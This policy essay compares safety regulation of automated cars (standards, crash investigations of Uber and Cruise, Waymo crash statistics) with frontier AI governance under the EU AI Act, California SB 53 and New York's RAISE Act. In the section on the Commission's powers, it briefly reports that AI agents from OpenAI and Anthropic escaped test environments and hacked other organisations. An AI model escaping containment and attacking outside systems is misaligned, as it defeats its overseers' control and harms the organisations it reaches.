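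Only some of this can be credited to UL or ISO. Safety cases and the legal phrase "unreasonable risk" are older than the industry's documents on automated driving. Companies could also influence the UN rules directly. The carmakers' and suppliers' associations submitted papers to the drafting group, as did SAE International, governments and the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation. The representative of OICA, the carmakers' international association, said the industry was satisfied with the result. This may have been because the rules suited the companies too well, or simply because they wanted one set of rules for many markets.

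Regulators had practical reasons to write their own texts. ISO sells its standards, so a law that incorporated one would require people to pay to read their legal duties. A government that adopted ISO/TS 5083 unchanged would have exempted systems already under development when it was published, and one that adopted UL 4600 unchanged would have let the assessor work for the developer. The history of automated-driving standards suggests that lawmakers are more likely to borrow a frontier AI standard's vocabulary for duties they write themselves than to make the standard compulsory word for word.

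### When a safety case is weak

An authority's options depend mainly on whether the company needs its permission.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who examines the maker's safety evidence | Main powers if it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current US law | In force | NHTSA, if it investigates | Recall for a defect that poses an unreasonable risk |
| SELF DRIVE Act | Not passed | NHTSA, on request | Civil penalties for breaking the safety-case duty; recall |
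| UN Regulation | Adopted, probably in force from January 2027 | Approval authority, before sale | Refuse or withdraw approval |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Approval authority, before sale | Refuse or withdraw approval |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Passed, with the full system planned for 2027 | Government, before authorisation | Refuse, suspend or withdraw authorisation; fines |

Suppose a maker claims that its car stops reliably for school buses but has tested this only in daylight. A European authority that notices the gap can withhold approval until the maker tests it at night. In the United States, even under the SELF DRIVE Act, the car could already be on sale when NHTSA asked for the safety case. The agency might be able to penalise the maker for an incomplete safety case, but to get the cars off the road it would probably have to show that they failed to stop for buses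 at night, or that the risk was serious enough to count as a defect.

Approval before sale also has a weakness, because makers can choose which country's authority to approach under the UN Regulation. A lenient authority could approve a car for many other countries. At the January session, Switzerland asked whether a provision on the authorities' powers also applied to countries that receive an approved vehicle. Britain's representative said it applied only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A receiving country that finds a car breaking the rules can complain to the granting authority and stop sales in the meantime, but it has to find the problem without having done the original assessment. The drafting group has put mutual recognition of approvals on its list of provisions to review.

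Under British law, the people who supply the evidence can also face criminal charges themselves if they withhold safety information from the government or give it false information. The offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. In the United States, the SELF DRIVE Act would leave companies open to ordinary negligence claims even if they complied with it. After a crash, an injured person's lawyer could then try to obtain a safety case that nobody at NHTSA had read and use it to show what the company knew about the risk before it sold the car.

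## What legal force AI standards have

Regulators borrowed vocabulary from the car standards but rarely gave the standards legal effect. The EU's AI Act has a procedure for giving AI standards legal effect by listing them. A listed standard stays voluntary, but a company that follows it has an advantage in any dispute with an authority. By December 2026 only one AI standard had been listed, and it concerns "high-risk" uses of AI, not frontier models.

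### From request to legal effect

That standard is EN 18286, on quality management. It went through five steps:

1. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects. Standards bodies can decline such a request, but both accepted, as the European Commission noted when it replaced the request in 2025.
2. JTC 21's experts wrote the draft, with Commission officials observing.
3. National bodies commented and voted. For the drafts still to come, the Commission said in late 2025 that it would check whether each was fit for listing before the public enquiry, according to ETUC.
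4. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July 2026. It still had no legal effect under the Act.
5. The Commission compared the finished text with the Act and listed it in October, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

The presumption of conformity began with the listing. Suppose a company sells software that screens job applicants and follows EN 18286 in full. If an authority considers the company's procedure for reporting incidents inadequate, the authority has to show why, whereas without the standard the company would have to show that the procedure was good enough. But the company must actually follow the standard, and an authority can ask for its records to check.

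The Commission can also limit or end the presumption by restricting or withdrawing a standard's listing if a member state or the European Parliament objects to it. UL 4600 has no official standing that a public body could withdraw.

### What EN 18286 leaves open

Every listed standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the law. According to Lumenova AI (2025), which sells AI-governance software, the annex to EN 18286 covers Article 17(1), on quality management, and the first sentence of Article 11(1). That sentence requires a provider to write the technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date.

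Most of the requirements for the AI system itself are in Articles 9 to 15. They cover risk management, training data, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. EN 18286 gives no presumption that a system meets them. If the maker of the recruitment software followed the standard, an authority would have to presume that its written procedure for checking training data was adequate. But the authority could still find a breach of Article 10 if the data contained hardly any women.

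The standard's legal effect therefore largely excludes the AI system itself. Standards on the remaining subjects would extend the presumption of conformity to the system, but even those may mostly prescribe methods.

### When a provider ignores the standard

A provider that does not follow EN 18286 has to show in some other way that its quality management meets Article 17. Its technical documentation must also describe the solutions it used in place of any harmonised standard to meet the requirements on the system itself. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an authority can demand everything needed to demonstrate that the system complies. If the provider's evidence falls short, it has breached the Act, not the standard.

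Certain EU safety laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside body, if it has followed harmonised standards. The Digital Omnibus keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the system. EN 18286 covers one sentence of those requirements. If the other standards are still missing when the duties for these products begin in August 2028, manufacturers will have to pay an outside assessor.

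So delay doesn't always suit industry, because a manufacturer that wants to assess its own products needs the standards finished.

The Commission has an alternative if the standards bodies fail. Article 41 of the Act lets it write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity. It must first have requested a standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

- no standards body accepted the request;
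- the standard did not arrive by the deadline;
- the standard does not deal adequately with fundamental rights;
- the standard does not comply with the request.

There must also be no standard on the subject listed in the Official Journal, and none expected there within a reasonable period. CEN and CENELEC have already missed the deadline, so for most of the ten subjects the decision depends on what counts as a reasonable period. A provider that departs from a common specification must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Even if the Commission never uses this power for AI, having it should give the Commission some leverage over a slow committee.

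### How high-risk duties reach a frontier developer

If a recruitment firm turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants, the high-risk duties fall on the firm. The chatbot's developer must cooperate, which includes telling the firm about known limitations and giving it technical access for testing.

Under European Union law, the duty to cooperate doesn't apply if the developer has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A developer could put that restriction in its terms of use, and a customer who ignored it would have to prove the tool's compliance with much less information. Separate provisions on supply contracts may still require some cooperation when the developer supplies a model for a high-risk product.

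Frontier developers have separate duties under the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. No harmonised standard covers these duties. The Commission hasn't requested one, so it can't write common specifications for these models under Article 41.

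### What signing the Code of Practice does

Until a harmonised standard exists, a provider may rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to demonstrate that it meets the duties the code covers. A provider that does not sign the code must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses. The Act requires the Commission to take a provider's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

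By August 2025, the code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to meet the same legal duties, but can't point to the code as evidence that it does.

Signing the code doesn't give a company the presumption of conformity. The European Parliament points out that only harmonised standards do, although the Commission presents the code as a comparable practical tool. The difference may be small when a company follows a precise commitment, because the Commission has endorsed the code and could hardly call compliance with it inadequate. It matters more where the code leaves the company a choice, such as where to set its top risk tier. If the Commission thinks the tier is too high, the company has to justify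 it and can't rely on a presumption that it was right.

The code does not currently bind companies that reject it, and it has also lost a possible route to wider legal force. Until July 2026 the Commission could have approved it through an implementing act and given it "general validity" within the EU, which might have strengthened its effect on companies that had not signed. The EU removed that power in the Digital Omnibus, reasoning that codes with such limited legal effect did not strictly need formal approval. The Commission can still write common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

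### The Commission's powers over models

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or have independent experts do so, with access through the developer's interface or to the source code. If it finds a problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

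The first cases may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, and that a decision could be delayed until January.

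The companies have a serious legal argument, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption covers the incidents, the Act has much the same gap as ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600, which leave out some or all of the risk to the public from testing unfinished cars.

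If a developer under investigation offers to reduce a systemic risk in a particular way, the Commission can also make that commitment binding by decision. The Digital Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office a similar power over systems that a developer builds on its own model. A company could therefore be legally required to follow a standard that remained optional for its competitors.

### California and New York

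California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, and a "frontier" model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In the framework, the company must describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices.

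SB 53 names no particular standard and makes none binding. A developer could meet the requirement to describe its approach to standards by explaining that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and found it unsuitable. But the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer doesn't follow its own published framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it.

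A developer that writes "we will follow ISO/IEC 42001" in its framework accepts a legal duty that it could have avoided with vaguer wording. Carmakers have the same reason not to promise publicly that they follow UL 4600. SB 53 does at least require a framework to cover a list of subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, security and the use of outside assessors.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This test was close to the one in American vehicle law, and it would have let the state challenge the release itself, not just a departure from the company's own policy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced most of it with a version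 of California's approach.

The agreed version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires developers to publish and follow a framework, and lets them choose the standards. Companies have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The law also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies. Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

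### Federal proposals

The main federal arrangement is the voluntary agreement between the White House and leading developers. President Trump has opposed state regulation, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The duties in California and New York may therefore depend on judges as well as legislators. Carmakers have also sought protection from differing state rules, and the SELF DRIVE Act would give them some in return for a safety case.

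In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a much stricter federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though his outline is not a bill before Congress. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. It would go further than vehicle approval because the government could intervene before the product existed.

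David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Large developers could afford such rules more easily than small ones. But a chief executive who feared the technology might propose the same law as one who wanted to burden competitors, so Amodei's support alone is weak evidence of capture. The details of a bill would be stronger evidence, especially who chose the evaluators and whether small developers had to pay for them.

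### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is worth

Companies can already obtain a certificate to show customers for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had one. An auditor first reads the company's policies, risk assessments and list of chosen controls, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether the company does what its documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

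An ISO/IEC 42001 audit covers a company's management system, not its models. The company has some choice over what the auditor checks, because it can leave out some of the controls in the standard's annex if it explains why.

BSI (2026) compared the standard with the duties in Article 17 of the AI Act. The table gives the main results.

| Duty in Article 17 | What ISO/IEC 42001 offers |
|---|---|
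| Strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing |
| Design and testing of each AI system | Requirements for the process, with selectable controls |
| Data management | Selectable controls |
| Monitoring after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting serious incidents | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities | Nothing |

BSI sells standards and certification, so it benefits if companies think they need both ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286. But the mismatch is real, and it is why the Commission asked for a separate European standard.

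A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity because the Commission has not listed the standard. More audits would not change that, because the presumption comes from following a listed standard, and for EN 18286 a company doesn't need a private certificate. A certified company can still use its ISO/IEC 42001 records as part of its evidence of meeting Article 17, but the company has to fill the gaps and persuade the authority. The certificate is more useful in contracts, where a customer can require it and end the contract if the company loses it.

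### Which car rules these resemble

| AI arrangement | Who examines the evidence | Closest arrangement for cars |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A private auditor, if the company hires one | Voluntary use of UL 4600 |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State officials, mainly after publication | Voluntary safety self-assessments, made compulsory |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | The Commission, without having to approve the release | US recall powers, with more duties before release |
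| Most high-risk systems under the AI Act | The provider; authorities on request | The SELF DRIVE Act's safety case |
| Some biometric systems and regulated products | An outside body, before sale | Approval under the UN Regulation |

Europe requires approval before sale for automated vehicles but not for frontier models. The developer decides when to release a model, but the Commission can order it off the market. The Commission can act when a developer has failed to assess a risk properly, even if nobody has been hurt. This gives it an advantage over the American vehicle regulator, which has to find a safety defect before it can order a recall.

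Most high-risk AI systems don't need outside approval either. Among the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as hiring, education and border control, outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems, according to the European Union. A provider of facial-recognition software may assess its own system if it has applied harmonised standards in full. Until those standards exist, it needs an outside assessor. If the software runs on the provider's own general-purpose model, the AI Office is generally responsible for that assessment and must delegate it to an approved body. A frontier developer could therefore need an outside assessment before selling such a product, but the assessment would cover only that product, not the model it runs on.

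### Models already on the market

ISO/TS 5083 exempts driving systems that companies were already operating or developing when ISO published it. The AI Act gives existing high-risk systems similar but narrower relief. A system already on the market when the Act's high-risk duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

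The European Union clarified that selling a single unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model from the new duties. A company could therefore rush one copy of its recruitment software onto the market in November 2027 and keep selling that design without meeting those duties. The exemption doesn't cover systems still under development at the deadline, and it ends if the design changes significantly.

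The relief for general-purpose models ends on 2 August 2027, the deadline for providers to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. GPT-5 did not qualify because OpenAI released it five days after the 2025 cut-off. Few of the models that did qualify are likely to matter commercially by the time the relief ends. In California, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a model released before 2026 needs no report unless the developer substantially modifies it. The developer's framework has no such exemption and had to be in place from the day the law took effect.

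## What crash investigations and crash rates show about process standards

A binding process standard protects people only if following it makes companies' products safer. For cars, the evidence comes from investigations of single crashes and from crash rates over millions of miles.

### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't enforce them.

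The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 44 miles an hour, the car needed about two seconds of hard braking to stop. But the software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as one or the other several times, and finally as a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

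The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash altogether. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert, began to slow gently and hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had switched it off because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British safety organisation, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed.

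Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to cover these gaps. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and there was no sign that anyone had reviewed hers.

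Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in that job. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's drug-impaired crossing and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. It recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system, which the company expected to take until 2024. Uber sold its self-driving division in early 2021.

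This is fairly good evidence that better procedures would have helped, since regular video checks could have caught operators who used their phones. But Uber already banned phones, and in the 11 months before the crash it had caught 18 operators breaking the ban and dismissed nine of them. An auditor who checked only for a phone policy would have found no problem.

SAE International had already issued a relevant standard, J3018, in March 2015. Its guidelines for testing prototypes on public roads covered the training and oversight of operators. Uber does not appear to have claimed that it followed them. UL 4600 would not be published for another two years.

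No authority acted on the basis of a standard. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor told the state's transport department to suspend Uber's testing. The state had not required an application for tests with a person in the car, so there was no permit to revoke. NHTSA had no standard for automated driving, and switching off the Volvo's emergency braking broke no federal rule because none required cars to have it. A local prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, according to the news report *NTSB US oversight of selfdriving vehicles is lacking*. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

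### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a danger. It is one way to reach a minimal risk condition, a concept ISO's 2020 Technical Report already covered. But a developer could follow that report and UL 4600 and still not consider that a person might be trapped under the car. Cruise had described a safety management system and a safety case in its 2022 safety report, although it does not appear to have published an independent assessment against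 UL 4600.

Cruise's dealings with regulators made matters much worse. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the company had shown it video only up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had played all of it. Cruise later hired a law firm, which found that staff had tried to play the full video, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that staff had not mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

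| Authority | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | State rules on automated vehicles: unreasonable risk and misrepresentation | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits, October 2023 |
| NHTSA | Vehicle defect law | Recall of 950 cars, November 2023 |
| NHTSA | Federal order to report crashes | $1.5 million penalty, 2024 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Duty to give the commission full and accurate information | $112,500 penalty, 2024 |
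| US Justice Department | Criminal law on false records in a federal investigation | $500,000 fine in a deferred-prosecution agreement, 2024 |

The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which is little for a subsidiary of General Motors, and all were for what Cruise had said or left out. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. According to a California State Assembly document that covers testing up to November 2025, Cruise is the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

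The crash also exposed a gap in a rule about evidence. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a vehicle's data recorder as one that stores sensor information for the 30 seconds before a collision, but Cruise's worst error came after the collision. Although Cruise had its own video, a company that recorded only what the definition covers would have had much less to show investigators.

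Investigations are good at finding mechanisms like these, some of which recur. In March 2023 another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that the software had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where this one ended, and had rejected laser data that showed its true position. In Tempe, too, the sensors had detected the obstacle and the software had mishandled the data. A standards committee can usefully ask developers what their software does when it discards a correct measurement.

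Investigators mostly study failures. Uber had no working safety management system and Cruise said it had one, yet a car from each company hit a pedestrian. We can't tell from two crashes whether such systems make crashes rarer.

### The rule of three

The two billion kilometres that a developer would have to drive on German motorways without a fatal crash are one case of a general rule. Suppose a car makes n independent trips, each with the same small probability p of killing someone. The probability of no deaths at all is:

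(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest risk that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". If the true risk were higher than 3/n, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5 per cent.

Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had travelled the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times. Even if every trip had been harmless, the upper limit on the risk, by the rule of three, would have been about one death in 17,000 trips. That limit is equivalent to one death in less than 200,000 miles, hundreds of times the rate for the average American driver.

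*Driving to Safety*, a RAND study (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), contains the best-known calculation of this kind. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. The same calculation can be done with the European Union's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation.

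| Maximum death rate to be shown | Driving needed without a death | Time for 100 cars driving day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years at 25 miles an hour |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours | 34 years |

One death during the test raises the required distance by more than half, to about 435 million miles in the American case. Showing that a car is ten times safer than the average driver would take 2.75 billion miles without a death.

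A large commercial fleet would reach 30 million hours much sooner. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled 4,488 cars in November. Driving day and night, that many cars would take about nine months. But the public would be sharing the road with them during those months, so the calculation can check a decision to launch only after it has been made.

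### Waymo's crash rates

By June 2026 Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so its headline comparison doesn't include a separate death rate. If there had been no deaths, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the human average. Less severe crashes are far more common, so they provide more evidence.

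| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The crash counts are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals use the exact Poisson method and treat the human rate as known. They are narrow enough to rule out luck as the explanation, even with only three serious crashes, but they do not account for errors in the human benchmark, which matter more.

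That benchmark comes from police records and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers, using a national estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to police. This adjustment is uncertain, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

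The choice of city makes a larger difference. Waymo's cars had similar injury crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. But the rate for human drivers was 6.71 in San Francisco and only 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the reduction was 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles. A company could therefore report a larger overall reduction by expanding in places where people crash more often, without changing its cars.

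The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo acknowledges that it can't produce a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Insurance data do allow a comparison with newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Over 25.3 million Waymo miles, claims for bodily injury were 92 per cent lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90 per cent lower than for the latest human-driven models, so modern safety equipment explains little of the gap.

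Waymo's staff also wrote the papers behind the main comparison. This is a reason for some caution, but the papers were peer-reviewed, the crashes come from reports that federal law requires, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. When the mileage total was lower, Hawkins (2026) noted in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates still considered the data incomplete.

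*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) also uses the federal reports, but without Waymo's mileage. It covers every company that files them and compares the mix of crash types with that of human drivers. It finds patterns consistent with Waymo's, but a mix can't show whether crashes are becoming rarer. For example, rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers, even though Waymo has 48 per cent fewer of them per mile. Their share is larger because other types have fallen even more, with injury crashes between vehicles at junctions down by 96 per cent.

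Cummings wrote in 2023 that self-driving cars seemed to be in rear-end collisions about twice as often as human drivers. Waymo's figures suggest that the problem is much smaller for crashes that hurt people, at least among its own cars. They don't directly contradict Cummings, since they leave out crashes without injuries and other companies' cars.

The method for such comparisons may become a standard. Waymo follows the RAVE checklist of good practices for these studies and reports that work is under way to turn it into an international standard. Scanlon, the checklist's first author, also led the work on Waymo's human benchmarks. As with the eleven companies' paper on automated driving, a leading firm has supplied much of the early thinking, this time on how to measure outcomes.

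### Failures that the average hides

Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo sent out a software update in late 2025 to fix this. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 cars, into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

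This might not show up in the injury statistics, because a car that passes a school bus usually hits nobody. Even if five such cars had each injured a child, Waymo's injury crashes would have risen only from 183 to 188, and the reduction would have fallen from 82.1 to 81.6 per cent. Waymo would still have easily met the 2019 industry paper's goal of a positive risk balance, meaning fewer crashes overall, but parents would reasonably regard those five injuries as a serious failure.

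The motorway failures followed a similar course. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The problem recurred that autumn when, according to the California DMV, three cars entered closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and another tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's motorways.

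Waymo then stopped using motorways throughout the country and filed two more recalls. The first concerned closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy in late November. The second concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and then had a collision. Waymo had already finished the update for this problem on 6 November.

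Waymo said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal, so they would not have changed the injury figures. The human benchmark also excludes motorways. Under the state's 2026 rules, the DMV can revoke a permit without waiting for a crash if it finds an "unreasonable risk" or an "imminent hazard". The rules don't define unreasonable risk, as Inside Global Tech points out. This gives the department a lot of discretion, but also lets it act on kinds of failure that nobody had thought to list.

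D'Agostino and colleagues distinguish "lagging" measures, such as injuries and deaths, from "leading" ones, such as near misses, hard braking and blocked roads. School-bus violations are leading measures. They are common enough to count long before a child is hurt, so they are a better early test of whether a fix has worked. But nobody knows exactly how many violations correspond to one injury.

A firm that looks hard for faults and reports them promptly will probably have more recalls than one that doesn't, so a recall doesn't prove that a company is careless. The repeated failures are more worrying, because they suggest that Waymo approved fixes that did not fully work. Waymo uses its safety case and internal approval process to decide whether software is safe enough to release, and treats the crash data as a later check on that process. By that check, the low injury rate is good evidence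 that the process works as a whole, but the school bus failures are evidence against the part that checks repairs.

### Does following a standard predict safety?

No study appears to have compared developers of automated vehicles by the standards they follow. The closest is a 2024 study by Chen and Shladover, described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. It compared the crash rates of driverless Waymo and Cruise cars in San Francisco with those of Uber's human drivers and of automated cars with a supervisor on board. If one company had done better, its standards might have been the reason, but so might its sensors, its budget or the streets it chose.

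None of the evidence so far can isolate the effect of a standard, because nobody has observed the same company with and without one. The investigations explain how particular cars failed, and the crash rates show how often one company's cars crash. To measure that effect, researchers would also need to know which companies conform, and a company that follows UL 4600 doesn't have to tell anyone.

Most developers have also driven too few miles to be ranked by crash rate. The California State Assembly put the total for all driverless testing in the state at 4.2 million miles in the year to November 2025. At Waymo's injury-crash rate, that distance would produce about three injury crashes.

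Other industries offer better data. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examines OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace safety that ISO 45001 has since replaced. It combines certification records with the injury figures that American workplaces report to the government, and compares certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones before and after certification.

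They found that workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification. This selection effect would make certified firms look safer even if the standard did nothing. But injuries and illnesses also fell by about a fifth after certification, relative to the comparison group.

Both comparisons are necessary. Suppose certified factories had five injuries per 100 workers before certification and four afterwards, while uncertified factories had six throughout. A customer who looked only at the later figures would see a gap of two injuries per 100 workers and might credit the standard with all of it, although half the gap existed before certification.

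The study's design removes differences that stay constant over time, but not every source of bias. A factory might seek certification just after hiring a manager who cares about safety, and that manager might have reduced injuries without it. Still, this is much stronger evidence than a list of certified companies with good records, and it suggests that an audited process standard can do some good.

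The evidence on quality management is weaker. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies that had adopted ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, with similar companies that had not. Injury rates fell slightly among the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. This isn't surprising, since ISO 9001 is not mainly about safety, but it suggests that the subject of a management standard matters and that a reduction found for one standard may not hold for another.

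Neither result transfers easily to automated cars. Workplace injuries are frequent, and an outside auditor has to certify the workplace, while UL 4600 lets a company use its own assessor. A factory's managers also know the injured workers and pay for their absence, whereas a robotaxi company's failures may hurt strangers.

Suppose that following UL 4600 reduced injury crashes by a fifth. If a fleet that didn't follow it had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the same rate as Waymo's, a fleet that did would have about 0.54. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each fleet would have to drive about 530 million miles, nearly twice what Waymo had driven by June 2026. The fleets would also have to be alike in every other respect.

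New regulations may provide a better test. If countries adopt the UN's requirements for safety management systems and safety cases at different times, researchers could compare the same maker's cars before and after each adoption, using cars in countries that had not yet adopted the requirements as the comparison group. They would need crash reports and mileage from every country in the same format. Deaths would still be too rare to show much, so researchers would have to rely on injuries, near misses and violations such as passing a stopped school bus.

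## What can be measured for frontier AI, and where the comparison with cars fails

Waymo's crash rates depend on known mileage, compulsory crash reports and police records of human drivers' crashes. A regulator could base an outcome standard on those figures. Frontier AI developers have test scores, user complaints and usage counts, but nobody has combined these into a comparable rate.

| What an outcome standard needs | Automated cars | Frontier models |
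|---|---|---|
| A unit of exposure | Miles or hours driven | None agreed |
| Events to count | Crashes, graded by severity | Failed tests and reported incidents, under varying definitions |
| A benchmark | Human drivers on the same streets | None for most tasks |
| A record of the worst outcomes | Road deaths every year | No catastrophe to count |

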